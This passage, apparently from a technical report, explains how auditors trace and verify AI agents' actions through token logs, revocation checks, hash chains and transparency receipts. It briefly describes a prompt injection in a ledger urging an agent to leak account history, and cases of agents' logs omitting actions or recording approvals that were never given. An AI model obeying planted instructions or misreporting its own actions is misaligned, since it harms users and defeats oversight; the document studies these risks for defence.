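JOHN'S ACCOUNT
AssumeRole  caller=John  role=EC2-dev  source_identity=John
            new_key=ASIAI44QH8DHBEXAMPLE  shared_event=bEXAMPLE

THE ROLE'S ACCOUNT
AssumeRole  caller=account 777788889999  role=EC2-dev
            source_identity=John
            new_key=ASIAI44QH8DHBEXAMPLE  shared_event=bEXAMPLE
```

When John uses the credentials, CloudTrail normally logs the same key identifier with each action, so the auditor can match the action to the AssumeRole entry. The identifier is safe to log because nobody can use the credentials without a separate secret key, which AWS leaves out of the log.

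The later entries identify the role but, by default, not the user. If ten agents share a role, the auditor has to go back to the AssumeRole entries to distinguish them. In the role's account, those entries identify the caller only by an account number and an internal identifier. The log in John's own account names him as the caller, and the shared event identifier connects the two entries. An auditor with access to only one of the accounts may not be able to connect them.

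AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* says the key identifier may also be absent or empty for security reasons. The entry may still contain the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credentials. These could be enough to find the right AssumeRole entry, unless several similar sessions began at the same time.

Source identity fills much of this gap. The caller supplies a name when taking on a role, and CloudTrail records it with each later action. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the name persists when the caller uses one role to take on another, and the caller can't change it. But source identity is optional unless an administrator requires it. The administrator should also restrict the permitted values, for example to the caller's own user name, because otherwise a compromised agent could supply somebody else's.

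For Ada's refund, AWS would allow the shop only one name, of 2 to 64 characters. To identify both Ada (`user-3107`) and the agent (`agent-17`), the shop could combine them as `user-3107=agent-17`. AWS's rules permit this, but the shop would then need a separate session for each employee the agent serves.

Companies whose staff sign in through AWS's IAM Identity Center can also use identity-enhanced role sessions, in which CloudTrail logs the user's identifier with every action the role takes (AWS, *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*).

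CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an Amazon service acts on behalf of someone who signs in through an employer or another outside login system. If agent-17 asked one service to start a job in another, the final log entry might not include Ada's name.

### GitHub's hashed tokens

Companies increasingly let agents change code hosted on GitHub. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that audit log entries for actions made with a token include a hash of the token, the type of credential and, where applicable, its scopes. In September 2023, GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* announced a public test that added hashes of tokens and keys to the records of Git events, such as uploads of new code.

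The hash works best when an investigation starts from a leaked token. The company hashes the token and searches the audit log for the result to find what the thief did with the token. Tracing an action back to the token's issuance is harder, because the hash doesn't show who requested the token or when. The auditor needs a record of the token's creation that contains the same hash or token identifier. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists both fields.

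The credential type field in GitHub's log can help distinguish agents from people. If a company installs its agent as a GitHub App, the log shows that an app made the change. If a developer gives the agent her personal access token, the log shows her account and a personal token, so an auditor can trace the change only to her, whether or not she made it herself.

### Shared keys, missing identifiers and expired logs

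An auditor can't trace an action beyond the action record if the credential used was shared. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes an example from Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. In the example, Ezra is a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one of them disputes a purchase, the store can't prove who authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. The shop would have a milder version of this problem if its six copies of agent-17 shared a key.

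Some services don't accept tokens at all. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at Cred, which is developing a product for delegating credentials, raised this with the IETF in May 2026. Consumers' agents will shop at many retail sites that have no OAuth issuer and recognise customers only by a session cookie, a string that the site gives the browser after login. These sites create no access token, so the auditor has no issuance event to find. Sweeney wants a receipt that is tied to the content of the action and works with or without OAuth. His company would benefit from demand for such receipts, but the problem he describes is real, and the sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, which have OAuth-style scopes and expiry times, don't solve it.

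If the payment log lacks a token identifier, the auditor has to match records by time, agent and amount. This would probably work for Ada's refund, because her token covers one order. It would often fail with broad `refunds.write` tokens. If agent-17 obtained a new five-minute token every ten seconds, about 30 would be valid at any moment, and the agent could have used any of them. Microsoft reports that before it introduced linkable token identifiers, investigators relied on complex matches between tables, often with limited accuracy.

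The issuer should create the identifier, because the auditor can't rely on one that the agent supplies. Microsoft's sign-in logs, for example, group related sign-ins by a correlation ID, but Microsoft can't guarantee that the ID is accurate because it depends on values from the client.

Logs can also expire before anyone needs them. Suppose the shop keeps payment records for seven years but deletes issuance events after 90 days. The event for t-5520 would disappear on 3 January 2027, and an auditor who started work in February would have the token identifier but no record of its issuance. AWS customers can have this problem without choosing a short retention period, because they can view only the most recent events in the CloudTrail console unless they set up continuous delivery of their logs to storage.

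The shop should keep issuance events, grants and registry history for at least as long as the action records that depend on them. Storage would cost little, since the issuance events for 10,000 refunds a day, at one kilobyte each, would take up about 26 gigabytes after seven years. The personal data in those records is a better reason to limit how long the shop keeps them.

#### How the gaps add up

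Suppose each of the five links survives 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of complete traces is then

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77%. Out of 10,000 refunds, roughly 2,260 would have at least one gap. Pay-9's refund needs an extra match, from t-5521 to t-5520, and if that also survives 95% of the time the share falls to about 74%. To get complete five-link traces for 95% of refunds, the shop would need each link to survive about 99% of the time.

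The 95% figure is assumed for illustration, and real links don't fail independently, since one outage can erase several kinds of record at once. If the same 5% of refunds lost all five links, 95% of traces would still be complete, but only 75% would be complete if no refund lost more than one link. The 77% estimate is therefore close to the worst case for links of this reliability. It is of little use for predicting the effect of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a route that leaves gaps.

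An auditor may still be able to answer the main questions from an incomplete trace. If the shop has lost grant g-604, the issuance event for t-5520 still identifies Ada and agent-17, so the auditor can go straight to the registry. The auditor loses only the details of the approval, including the wording that Ada saw. A missing token identifier is a more serious problem because the auditor needs it to find the issuance event.

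### Tokens that the issuer never created

Sometimes the payment log contains a token identifier that matches no event in the issuer's log. Before concluding that the token was forged, the auditor has to rule out other explanations. The issuer may have deleted the event on schedule, its log may have failed for a few minutes, or the token may have come from another issuer. An agent may also have created the token by narrowing an existing one, as in Prakash's protocol, in which case the issuer has a record only of the original.

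Neighbouring entries in the issuer's log help distinguish these cases. If events continue steadily before and after 10:01:40, scheduled deletion is unlikely and a long outage is impossible. The record of which key the payment system used also helps. If that key belongs to a different system, or the issuer had already retired it, forgery becomes the more likely explanation.

The attackers in the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023 forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key, so the tokens had no genuine issuance events for an auditor to find. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that reviewed the intrusion, the State Department discovered it through unusual access in its email logs, which were action records. The attackers could create tokens without the issuer, but they had to present them to the email service, which logged what they did. The Board also found that Microsoft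 didn't know how the attackers had obtained the key.

The shop can check for forged tokens every night, without waiting for unusual activity. It could list the identifiers and hashes of all the tokens the payment system accepted that day, and remove those that match an event in the issuer's log. Somebody should then investigate the remaining tokens. With 10,000 refunds a day, a computer could make the comparison in seconds. An attacker who could also write to the issuer's log could defeat the check by adding a false issuance event for each forged token.

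## How can an auditor tell what was permitted at the moment of the action?

A complete trace leads from a refund back to the token's issuance, but the issuer may have created that token minutes before the agent used it. In those minutes somebody could have withdrawn the permission or changed the rules behind it. An auditor has to establish four facts about the moment of the refund:

- The token had not expired.
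- The issuer had not revoked it.
- The policy then in force allowed the refund.
- The payment system accepted it.

A token's validity, the current policy and the payment system's decision don't always match. If the shop lowers its refund limit from €50 to €40 at 10:02 without changing existing tokens, token t-5520 is still unexpired and unrevoked, but the new policy wouldn't allow a €42 refund. The payment system might also accept an expired token because of a fault or, while working correctly, refuse a valid one because it can't reach the issuer.

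Current permissions don't show what was permitted in October. If the auditor asks the issuer about t-5520 in February, she will learn that it is inactive, because every five-minute token from October has expired by then. The shop may also have changed agent-17's limits after the refund.

### A refund 20 seconds after revocation

Suppose agent-17 uses t-5520 to send the refund itself instead of starting pay-9. The payment system keeps a copy of the issuer's list of revoked tokens and fetches a new copy every 60 seconds, most recently at 10:02:40. At 10:03:00 the customer-service manager revokes the token because the customer now wants a replacement kettle. At 10:03:20 the payment system accepts a refund of €42.

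```
ISSUER
10:00:00  issued=t-5520  max=50.00  expires=10:05:00  policy=v12
10:03:00  revoked=t-5520  by=user-2040

PAYMENT SYSTEM
10:02:40  fetched revocation list  t-5520 not on it
10:03:20  token=t-5520  action=refund  order=8841
          amount=42.00  list=10:02:40  result=ok
10:03:40  fetched revocation list  t-5520 on it
```

| Fact | Evidence | At 10:03:20 |
|---|---|---|
| The token had not expired | Expiry time in the issuance event | True, with 100 seconds left |
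| The issuer had not revoked it | The issuer's revocation entry | False since 10:03:00 |
| The policy allowed the refund | The text of version 12, with a €50 limit | True |
| The payment system accepted it | The payment log | True, using the list from 10:02:40 |

The refund was unauthorised, because the issuer had revoked the token 20 seconds earlier, but the payment system followed its rules. Its revocation list was 40 seconds old and wasn't due to refresh until 10:03:40. An auditor who checked only the token's expiry time would wrongly call the refund authorised, and one who checked only the issuer's log might wrongly conclude that the payment system had ignored a revocation.

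The finding depends on the `list` field in the payment log. Without it, the auditor would have to assume that the 10:02:40 refresh happened on schedule. The records don't show that agent-17 did anything wrong, since it may not have been notified of the revocation.

### How long can a revoked token keep working?

As API Evangelist (2026) points out, nobody can un-sign a token that is already in circulation. Revocation works only by giving the service newer information than the token contains. Until that information arrives, the service will accept the token. With a revocation list, this can last until

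min(token expiry, next refresh)

Token t-5520 was due to expire at 10:05:00, but the refresh at 10:03:40 would stop it first, so it could work for 40 seconds after the manager revoked it. If she had revoked it at 10:04:50, it would have expired ten seconds later, before the next refresh.

The refresh helps only if the new list contains the revocation. If the issuer also rebuilds its list once a minute, the payment system could fetch a copy that is nearly a minute old and keep it for another minute. A revoked token could then work for almost two minutes, unless it expired sooner. A failed refresh would extend the delay, so the shop needs a limit on how long the payment system may rely on an old list.

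Clock errors add to the uncertainty. If the two systems' clocks can differ by up to ε seconds, the latest possible acceptance, by the issuer's clock, is

min(token expiry, next refresh) + ε

With a possible error of 30 seconds, that is 10:04:10. The payment system's clock could have been 30 seconds fast, in which case it accepted the refund at 10:02:50, ten seconds before the revocation. The auditor can't tell from the times alone which came first, so they should report that the order is uncertain.

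The message confirming a revocation is weak evidence too. API Evangelist notes that OAuth's revocation standard allows for a delay before a revocation reaches every server, and requires the same success response for a token that never existed. If somebody mistyped the token, the request would appear to succeed while t-5520 continued to work. The auditor should look for the issuer's own entry for t-5520.

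### Comparing the ways to check for revocation

| Method | Delay before the service refuses the token | If the issuer is unavailable | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local signature check | Until the token expires | Refunds continue | The service's check, but nothing about revocation |
| Live introspection | Almost none, unless the service stores answers | Refunds stop | The issuer's answer at that moment, if either side logs it |
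| Status list | Until the service fetches an updated list | Refunds continue until the stored list expires | A signed list, if the service keeps it |
| Pushed signal | Often seconds, but with no guaranteed maximum | Refunds continue, but new signals may not arrive | A message with the time of the change, if the sender includes it |

A local check is adequate if the shop can tolerate a revoked token working until it expires, at most five minutes for t-5520. The auditor can still find the revocation in the issuer's log, but the payment system cannot detect it in time.

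*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, standardised the live check. With this check, the payment system would have queried the issuer at 10:03:20, received a response that t-5520 was inactive and refused the refund. If the issuer logs the query, its log times the revocation and the check by the same clock, so it shows which came first. But if the issuer were unavailable 0.1% of the time and the shop made 10,000 refunds a day at an even rate, about ten would fail each day. Storing each response for 30 seconds would reduce the number of queries, but a token could then work for up to 30 seconds after it was revoked.

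#### Status lists

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a list that covers many tokens. The IETF has approved the draft, and its editors are preparing it for publication. The issuer assigns each token a position in the list, where a single bit can show whether the token is valid. As with Singla's revocation list, the issuer doesn't learn which token the payment system is checking. Each list can include an expiry time, after which services must not rely on it, and an interval after which a newer version may be available.

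A "valid" entry doesn't prove that a token was unexpired or that it was ever issued. The service must check the token's own expiry first, because an expired token can still have a "valid" entry. Looker and colleagues recommend filling unused positions with the most common value, usually "valid". A forged token that pointed to an unused position would therefore pass the status check, so the auditor still needs the issuance event.

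The draft defines an optional way to request the list as it stood at an earlier time. Some servers may ignore the requested time and return the current list, so the auditor must check that the requested time falls between the returned list's creation and expiry. Looker and colleagues advise issuers not to offer this feature without strong reasons, because a service that had received someone's token could look up its past status and learn, for example, when an employer had suspended that person's credential. They also advise services to delete old lists they no longer need, and an issuer may stop publishing a list once all its tokens have expired.

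The shop should therefore save each list that the payment system uses, along with the token's position in it. At one bit per token, a list for 10,000 refunds is 1,250 bytes. Saving one every minute would take about 1.8 megabytes a day, before compression and signatures.

#### Pushed signals

With pushed signals, the issuer sends the service a message when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines these messages. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the profile as a final standard in September 2025.

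A CAEP message has one field for when its sender created it and an optional field for when the change happened. The auditor needs both times, which are 168 seconds apart in the standard's examples. That gap is illustrative, not measured, but with the same delay the warning about t-5520 would have left the issuer at 10:05:48, after the token had expired. The payment system should also log when each message arrived, since neither field contains that time.

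CAEP has no event for revoking one access token. The shop could send "session revoked", but if the message identified the session only by Ada's account, it would apply to all her sessions. "Token claims change" can identify t-5520 by its `jti` and give new values for its fields, such as a limit of zero. However, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't include that event among its use cases, which cover changes to sessions, login credentials and devices, so a product could comply with the profile and still be unable to act on a change to one token.

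For refunds, a sensible combination would be pushed signals for speed and a regular status list to catch any lost signals. Introspection is worth the overhead for large payments.

### Revoking an agent's sub-agents

If agent-17 had passed the refund to pay-9, revoking t-5520 might not have been enough, because pay-9 would have had its own token, t-5521. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) extends a revocation to other tokens based on the same grant where applicable. That would revoke t-5521 only if the issuer had kept it linked to Ada's grant.

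xChk, a login service that also registers agents, bases revocation on the agents instead. According to MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, each agent's record can contain the identifier of its parent. When somebody deletes agent-17, the service finds every agent whose parent is agent-17, then every agent whose parent is one of those, and continues until it finds no more. It revokes all of them and their API keys. If pay-9 had started two helpers, they would lose access as well. None of these agents can restore the others, so recovery requires authority from a separately verified person.

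A cascade like this can miss agents. xChk uses parent records to determine which agents to revoke, but the delegation chains in tokens come from information supplied by developers who integrate with it. If a token showed that pay-9 received its authority from agent-17 but pay-9's record listed a different parent, deleting agent-17 would leave pay-9 active. The cascade might also miss a sub-agent that agent-17 started partway through, unless the service first stopped agent-17 from creating new ones.

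There is little evidence of how well xChk's cascade works. xChk's code is private, and its one documented outside customer uses it to log people in. MacGuire measured the response times of several public web addresses but doesn't report how long a cascade takes. The delay matters to an auditor because pay-9 could make a payment after the manager deletes agent-17 but before the service reaches pay-9's record. The log should therefore contain a separate revocation time for each agent.

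Tokens that agents can narrow on their own, as in Prakash's protocol, need a different approach because the issuer may not know that pay-9 exists. The service could check whether the issuer has revoked the token's starting block, which every narrower copy contains. Revoking that block would stop all the copies without anyone finding the agents that hold them.

Singla's registry-based protocol lets a principal revoke all or part of an agent's grant. An agent with the status "active" may therefore have lost the permission the auditor is investigating.

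### Rebuilding permissions at a chosen time

Each authorisation transition record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit draft contains the previous state, the new state, the cause of the change and the person or system responsible. Suppose the shop had also lowered the limit on Ada's grant to €42 at 10:01:30, after confirming that the customer had paid no return postage. In simplified form, the records would be:

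```
10:00:00  none -> max 50.00       cause=approval    by=user-3107
10:01:30  max 50.00 -> max 42.00  cause=no postage  by=issuer
10:03:00  max 42.00 -> none       cause=revocation  by=user-2040
```

To find what was permitted at a given time, the auditor applies the records in order, up to the last one before that time. Agent-17 could refund up to €50 at 10:01:00 and up to €42 at 10:02:00, but could refund nothing at 10:03:20. The token would have had a €50 limit throughout, because the shop can't edit a token after signing it.

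An auditor can also find some gaps in the records by checking that each record's previous state matches the new state in the record before it. If the 10:01:30 record were missing, the limit would appear to jump from €50 to €42 without a cause. This check can't detect a missing final record, so if the shop lost the 10:03:00 entry, the auditor would conclude that agent-17 still had permission to refund €42 at 10:03:20.

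These records show what the issuer had authorised, but not which lists and signals had reached the payment system. The auditor needs a second timeline for those. The issuer's timeline shows that the 10:03:20 refund was unauthorised, and the second timeline shows why the payment system still processed it.

#### Why old policies must be kept

Rules can change while an agent's grant stays the same. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a procurement agent that manages orders for days or weeks while policies and approvals change. Their sample transition record belongs to one task, so a company-wide change might not appear in that task's records unless the company adds it.

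The shop should keep the full text of every policy version, with the times when it took effect and ended. If somebody has overwritten version 12, the auditor can't use the entry `policy=v12` to find the rules that applied. The auditor also needs the facts the policy relied on, such as Ada's job and region on 5 October, because the same rules can produce a different result after she moves to another department. Singla's registry stores each agent's permissions as a versioned, signed document, which would help if the registry keeps the old versions.

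The policy should specify whether a new version applies to existing tokens. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether version 12 or version 13 governed a token that was in use when version 13 took effect. If the new version does apply to existing tokens, the issuer has to revoke any that break the new rules, or the payment system has to check the current policy before each refund.

### Does each action need its own decision?

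In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that the system should check every action against the task and what the agent has already done, instead of relying only on authorisation at the start of the task. One reason to check so often, given in the survey *AI Identity*, is that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so verifying it once can't establish how it will behave later.

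Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night:

1. The system gives the agent ten minutes to read the report and ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. The agent may also open a support case with an outside company.
2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected data, so the system holds the report back while it removes the agent's access to the processor and the support service.
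3. Once every control point has confirmed the new restrictions, the system releases the report, and the agent goes on to read the ledgers.
4. A hostile instruction in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the system refuses.

The agent's original permission covered support cases, and nobody had revoked its credential. An auditor who checked only the credential would conclude that the agent was allowed to open the case. Under Silverlock's proposal, the log records the decision on each action and the version of the restrictions in force, so the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct them. The restrictions can only tighten during a task, and broader access requires a new one.

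The model has several drawbacks. All the agent's actions must pass through systems that can block them, and these systems must block an action if the shared task information they depend on is unavailable. The agent also has to wait for protected data until every control point confirms the new restrictions, and one missing confirmation blocks the data altogether. Silverlock expects broad restrictions to block some harmless actions too. He describes a reference design without reporting any tests, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network controls the design needs.

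A narrower token may achieve the same result with less work. Ada's token permits one refund of up to €50 on order 8841, so the payment system only has to check the amount and whether the token has been used, has expired or has been revoked. Silverlock also wants to make each agent's permissions smaller "so there is less to judge in the first place". In his example, the company could have left support cases out of the nightly task and required a separate token for them.

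That reply works when the issuer knows in advance which actions the task needs. It is less convincing when permissions are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading private accounts and sending messages outside the company. The issuer could make a new token for every action, but it would need to know what the agent had already read, and would in effect be making Silverlock's decision itself. For Ada's refund, a single-use token with a prompt revocation check is enough. The case for a decision on each action is stronger when an agent handles private data and can also contact outsiders.

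## Why should anyone believe the records, and what do they reveal?

The finding that agent-17's refund was unauthorised depends on two log entries. The issuer revoked token t-5520 at 10:03:00, and the payment system accepted it at 10:03:20. Changing the acceptance time to 10:02:50 would make the refund look authorised. The auditor therefore needs to know who could have falsified each entry.

| Party | What it could falsify | What might expose it |
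|---|---|---|
| Agent-17 | Its own log, for example by leaving out a refund or inventing an approval from Ada | The payment log and the issuer's record of the approval |
| The team that runs agent-17 | The agent's log, after something has gone wrong | The same two records, if other teams keep them |
| The issuer | The time of a revocation, or a grant that Ada never gave | The revocation lists that the payment system saved, and Ada herself |
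| The payment system's operator | The time or amount of a refund, or whether it happened at all | The bank's record of the payment |
| Whoever stores the logs | Any entry, or the version that a particular auditor receives | A fingerprint of the log that somebody else saved earlier |

The shop fills every role in this table. Its best outside evidence is the bank's record of €42 going to the customer's card, because nobody at the shop can edit it.

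### The agent's account of itself

An agent's log can contain information that no other system has, such as the instruction the agent received and the steps it considered. But the log comes from the software under investigation, and ordinary bugs can make it wrong even if nobody has tampered with the agent.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of coding agents. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes the language model's requests to other software and writes the log. Of 395 logs, 33 would have misled a reader because the harness had left out some of the model's output or labelled its own text as the model's. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33. Across 12 runs, it left out 27 requests that the model had made in parallel with others. The overall rate of about 8% therefore mostly reflects the faults of one harness, and others could do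 much better or worse.

A log can also be false when the agent and its harness both work correctly. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues inserted a small program that reported a failed software test as passed. The false result reached the model and was recorded in the log. The researchers got independent evidence from a trace of the programs' requests to the operating system.

Approvals need the same caution. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The agent logs the click, but it doesn't count because the company's policy requires a grant that covers the email, and the issuer has none. Likewise, if agent-17 logs "Ada approved", the auditor should look for the grant in the issuer's records.

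The service should record the request as it arrived, as Kühlewind and Birkholz want, rather than the agent's description of it. If agent-17 logs a refund of €42 but requests €420, the payment log will then contain €420. The service's log is independent of the agent's only if different people control them, since an administrator with access to both could change them together.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

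A hash chain makes each log entry depend on all the earlier ones. The payment system could build one like this, where H is a hash function and "+" joins two pieces of data:

```
entry 1  10:02:40  fetched revocation list   h1 = H(entry 1)
entry 2  10:03:20  t-5520  refund 42.00      h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
entry 3  10:03:40  fetched revocation list   h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
```

If an administrator changes the time in entry 2, the entry no longer produces h2. If he replaces h2 with the new value, h3 is wrong. But he can replace h3 as well, and then the altered chain passes every check. He could also delete entry 3, or entries 2 and 3, and the rest would still be valid. Signatures don't prevent this if he has the signing key.

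To prevent it, somebody outside his control must save a recent hash, called a checkpoint. If the bank received h3 at 10:04:00, the auditor would detect the change because the altered chain would end in a different value. The checkpoint doesn't help if he made the change before 10:04:00.

A hash chain also protects entries that were false when written. Zhao reports that Dai and colleagues deliberately introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, as expected, because a chain detects only changes made after the harness has written an entry. A log kept outside the harness detected all 28, but this result is less informative because the researchers chose the faults.

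### How a Merkle tree shortens the proof

Checking entry 2 against a checkpoint made a million entries later would mean working through a million hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four entries, it looks like this:

```
                     root = H(P + Q)
            P = H(A + B)          Q = H(C + D)
A = H(entry 1)  B = H(entry 2)  C = H(entry 3)  D = H(entry 4)
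```

The log keeper signs the root as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, he gives the auditor the entry and two other hashes, A and Q. The auditor then does the following:

1. She hashes entry 2 to get B.
2. She joins A and B and hashes the result to get P.
3. She joins P and Q and hashes the result to get the root.
4. She compares this root with the one in the signed checkpoint.

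If anyone has changed entry 2, the roots won't match. A and Q are called sibling hashes because each sits beside a value that the auditor computes herself. Together, A and Q form an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one sibling hash to the proof. With eight entries, a proof needs three hashes; with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries in a balanced log, it needs 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logs of this kind for agents' actions, cites an earlier design that needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

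The same tree supports a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, in the same order. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues give an example in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* where six hashes connect a log of 20 entries to a later version with 104, so the auditor doesn't have to read the 84 new entries.

### What a transparency receipt proves

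A company can pay someone else to run the log. The IETF published a standard for such services in June 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The architecture is known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its examples concern the origin of software, but it can handle any signed statement, and the audit draft that Birkholz wrote with Kühlewind proposes using it for agents' records. For the refund, it would work as follows:

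1. The payment system signs its record of the refund and sends it to the transparency service.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules on what it accepts.
3. It adds the record to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, which contains the record's position, the size of the log, the sibling hashes and a signature over the root.

The auditor recomputes the root from the record and the sibling hashes, then checks the signature. She can do this offline, even if the transparency service has closed. Microsoft describes essentially the same check for its signing-transparency service.

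A valid receipt proves that the log contained this exact record when the transparency service signed the receipt. The signature on the record shows that the payment system's key signed it. This evidence is stronger the sooner the payment system registered the record, because an administrator could have changed the record before then. He had five seconds to change the time of the refund if the system registered the record at 10:03:25, but nearly 14 hours if it registers each day's records at midnight.

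The receipt doesn't prove that the record is true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a signer can register false statements, or register some and withhold others. They also warn that the log may not list statements in the order their signers made them, so the auditor shouldn't use an entry's position to decide whether the refund or the revocation came first.

To deal with withheld statements, they advise rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service. The shop could similarly have the payment system refuse any token whose issuance event has no receipt. A thief with the issuer's signing key, like the attackers in the Storm-0558 intrusion, would then have to register each forgery in a log that the shop can search. However, agent-17 would have to wait for a receipt before each refund, and an outage at the transparency service would stop all refunds.

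The log can also lose entries legitimately. If a transparency service's signing key leaks, the service may roll its log back to a point before the leak and continue with a new key. An auditor who holds a receipt for a discarded entry would then need to find out why the log no longer contains it.

### Why separate witnesses matter

A dishonest log keeper could maintain two trees, showing the bank one that puts the refund at 10:03:20 and the auditor another that puts it at 10:02:50. Each tree would be internally consistent and every receipt would verify, so the auditor could discover the deception only by comparing her root with the bank's.

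Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is a separate party that saves each checkpoint and signs the next one only if a consistency proof shows that it extends the saved one. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' work, traces the idea to a gap in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. Certificate Transparency's designers recognised the danger of two conflicting versions but left how to compare them to future work. Later researchers proposed that a group of witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, and NovaFabric adopts this method.

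The number of signatures the auditor requires determines how many witnesses the log keeper must corrupt. If she requires signatures from t of n witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints must have at least

2t − n

witnesses in common. An honest witness would never sign both. With three signatures out of five, the log keeper therefore needs at least one dishonest witness, and with four out of five he needs three. But if the auditor requires four, she can't accept any new checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

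Commercial products have begun to include witnesses. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes one that Traefik planned to release by the end of September 2026. The witness receives checkpoints and proofs but not the log's contents, and a customer can let an outside auditor or a separate risk team control it. The outside auditor is the stronger choice, because the risk team and the log keeper may report to the same executive. Traefik says it has tested the product's token exchange and policy checks but doesn't report testing the witnesses.

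Witnesses protect only the entries covered by checkpoints they have already received. If the log keeper sends them a checkpoint every minute, he can still rewrite up to a minute of recent entries.

### A refund that nobody logged

Zhao proves that no method that reads only an agent's own log can establish that every action was authorised, however well the log resists tampering. The argument compares two possible histories. Suppose agent-17's log contains two refunds, both with valid grants. The agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without a grant and not logged it. The log's entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases.

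One refund without a grant disproves the claim that every refund had one, provided the issuer's log is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs an independent record that would include any unauthorised refund. The shop could compare its payment log with the bank's daily list. A payment that appears only on the bank's list points to a missing log entry, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened.

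The comparison may still leave the actor unknown. In Zhao's email example, the agent's signed log contains three messages, but the mail gateway recorded four. People also use the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Zhao recommends reporting the question as undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it, which in this case is a record of which program sent each message. This is more useful than a guess because the company can start keeping that record.

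Zhao's proofs assume that the independent party records events accurately and that the audited party can't alter those records. At the shop, the bank probably meets both conditions, but the payment system meets the second only if the team that runs agent-17 can't change the system's log.

### Attestation and transparency answer different questions

Attestation is evidence about where a record came from. In the weakest form, the payment system signs its own record, which shows only that somebody had its key. Remote attestation also shows the auditor which software the system was running, and with what settings, when it produced the record. Protected hardware in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes, and a separate verifier compares them with those of the approved version.

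A transparency receipt is instead evidence of when the record existed and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz let a record have both an attestation and a receipt, so the receipt also helps show whether anyone changed the attestation.

| Question about the payment record | Attestation | Transparency receipt | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the approved software produce it? | Yes | No | No |
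| Has anyone changed it since registration? | No | Yes | Only if the change affects a detail that the bank also has |
| Is the amount correct? | No | No | Yes, if the two match |
| Is another refund missing from the log? | No | No | Yes, for refunds that went through the bank |

Attestation does not ensure that records are complete. It would have confirmed that genuine SWE-agent software wrote the SWE-agent logs, but the logs would still have been incomplete.

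Attestation and transparency services can each fail if an attacker controls the party behind them. Where that is a concern, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend checking the attestation evidence against independent sources and registering records with several transparency services. They also suggest recording when attestation evidence was unavailable, so auditors don't have to guess whether it was lost or never existed.

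### Three cases the audit draft doesn't solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three cases that their design doesn't cover, including a service that refuses to record what happened. If the payment system kept no log, the auditor would have to find traces elsewhere. With an opaque token, the issuer's log might show a query from the payment system about t-5520 at 10:03:20, and the bank's list would show €42 leaving the account. She could infer the refund from these but would have no direct evidence that the payment system had linked that token to that payment.

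The operators in every role could also collude. That seems unlikely among three unrelated companies, but a single company often runs the agent, the issuer, the service and the logs, as the shop does, so its managers wouldn't need to conspire with anyone outside. An external witness would stop them from rewriting old entries undetected, but they could still agree on a false record before registering it. In that case, the customer's card statement would be better evidence than any number of receipts from the shop.

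The third is the alignment of the language model, meaning whether it pursues what people want from it. If agent-17 requests a refund when Ada wanted a replacement, and she approves it without reading carefully, every record can still be accurate, complete and properly attested. The records help her discover the mistake, but they don't make the model less likely to repeat it.

### What the trail reveals about people

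Most of these safeguards give more parties a copy of the evidence, or at least a sign that it exists. That matters little for a kettle refund, but people also use agents for private business. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer. The agent's records could show what she wanted and why, whereas her browsing history might show only that she had visited some airline websites.

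Suppose a user's agent contacts an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, and sends all three the same trace identifier, trace-88. Each learns only its own part of the plan. But if they compare their logs, or a data broker obtains them, the shared identifier links the three parts even if she gave each a different email address. Flanagan worries that information meant to establish trust in an agent could identify its user in this way.

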